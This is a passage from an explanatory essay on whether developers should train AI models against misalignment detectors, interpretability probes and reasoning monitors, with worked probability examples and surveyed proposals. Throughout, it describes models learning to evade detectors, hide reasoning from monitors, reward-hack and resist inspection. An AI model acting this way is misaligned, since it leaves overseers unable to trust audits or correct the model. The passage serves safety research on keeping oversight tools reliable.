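A developer can also use a tool to reject a bad model and train another, without adding the tool's reading to the loss. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass. If the developer adds the test to the loss, training will probably make that change, and the resulting model's chance of being aligned stays near 10%.

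Now suppose that the developer trains with one idea after another and keeps the first model that passes. The chance that this model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

Only 18% of models pass, so getting one that does takes between five and six training runs on average. If a second test of the same quality with independent errors were added, a model that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned, but getting one would take about 11 runs on average. The method achieves little when the odds are worse. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

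Rejection is safer because it applies so little selection. Picking the best of 8 training runs is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which means that it can make a rare accident at most eight times as likely. In the earlier example of a tool with a quirk that gave one model in 1,000 a falsely high score, the chance that at least one of eight runs has the quirk is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

Gradient steps don't convert exactly into bits. But if each of 10,000 steps supplied one bit about the tool, training could reach a disguise that random search would find once in $2^{10{,}000}$ attempts. Choosing among a few runs does add up, however, if each run builds on the previous winner. A hundred rounds of picking the best of eight could supply up to 300 bits. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so a check they consult often enough will become unreliable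 even if it is never part of the loss.

Another problem, raised by a reader, is that ideas for aligning models may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes the audit on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. One that passes on the third attempt, after two failures, has a chance of about 1%, because the failures are evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who ignores the failures and retrains until a model passes will always get one eventually, but it will have only a 10% chance of being aligned.

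A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* compared rejecting the models a tool flags with training on the tool. In the example, 50 of every 100 models from ordinary training are good, 40 have a fault the tool catches and 10 have a fault it misses. Rejecting the 40 leaves 10 faulty models in 60, or 17%. Training on the tool does better only if it repairs at least 34 of the 40 rather than teaching them to evade detection. The post's author objected that real models aren't wholly good or bad, since the same model may misbehave only on some occasions. The comparison also leaves out cost, and few developers can afford to discard large training runs.

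Repairing a training run takes fewer resources than starting again. Another commenter described a developer who watches a tool's estimate of reward hacking during training. When the estimate rises, the developer stops training, looks for tasks on which the model has suddenly improved, finds the loophole it is using and closes it. Training then resumes from a copy saved before the hacking began. A hack that the tool can't detect might still develop by chance, but the loss never rewards the model for evading the tool.

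Other proposals would allow limited training on the tools. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that some are better used in training and others kept in reserve. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow training on interpretability tools only once, at the end, because repeated training lets new misbehaviour arise after each round and removes only what the tools catch, so misbehaviour they miss can build up. Developers would evaluate the version from before this step, trust the new version no more than the old one, and keep both equally available.

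### Is rewarding readability as risky?

The argument for keeping auditing tools out of training is strongest when training would reward a particular reading from the tool, such as "not dishonest". Rewarding a network for having few connections doesn't directly train it to hide dishonesty from a probe, so the probe can still serve as a held-out check.

Kaufmann and colleagues developed a framework for written reasoning that supports this distinction. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the framework as splitting the reward into a part for the output and a part for the reasoning. If earning one makes the other harder to earn, training makes the reasoning less informative to a monitor. Training should make the reasoning more informative if the two rewards support each other, and have no effect if they are independent. The post suggests that a reward for readable reasoning may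 be roughly independent of most output rewards, whereas penalising any mention of reward hacking conflicts with an output reward that the model can earn by hacking. The experiments covered only written reasoning, so applying the framework to activations or weights is a guess.

Readability can also conflict with performance. The neurons of the SoLU models looked more readable than the computation was, even though nobody had penalised the models for any particular thought. A developer who trains for readability therefore needs a held-out check of it, such as whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. If the developer reads the model, penalises it for what they find and trains it again, the training again rewards hiding.

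One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a method that keeps inspection separate from training. The system learns by rewriting its own instructions in English, with its weights unchanged. The model has to be able to follow the instructions, so people can usually understand them too. Developers read them only after training ends, so the system doesn't learn to anticipate their objections. They can then edit the instructions or start again. But a more capable model might learn from instructions that people can't understand, and developers who restart often enough would again be selecting for instructions that look harmless.

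### How much do audits depend on these tools?

Spoiling a tool does little harm for now if auditors hardly use it. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Nanda considered its use there "experimental and non-load-bearing", and wasn't aware of a lie detector worth trusting. The main exception to this limited use was probes that detect misuse by a model's users. Developers may have come to rely on interpretability tools more since then.

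The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives interpretability a supporting role. For audits, it recommends behavioural tests, probes and automated investigations by language models, and it advises against treating any analysis of internals as sufficient evidence. An auditor who finds no mechanism for deception in the 30% of a model they examined knows nothing about the other 70%, so the survey recommends that every such report state how much of the model was examined. It also says that capable models may learn to resist inspection if they know the methods, even if those methods are never used in training. Keeping a check out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

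Tests of the tools give little reason to rely on them more. In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden habit in a model and measure how much a tool helps an AI auditor find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether help with planted habits carries over to natural ones. In *Pando*, the best internal tools added only a few percentage points to an auditor's predictions. The survey reports that activation oracles, which are among the tools Goodfire would hold back for the final test, don't yet give auditing agents a clear advantage.
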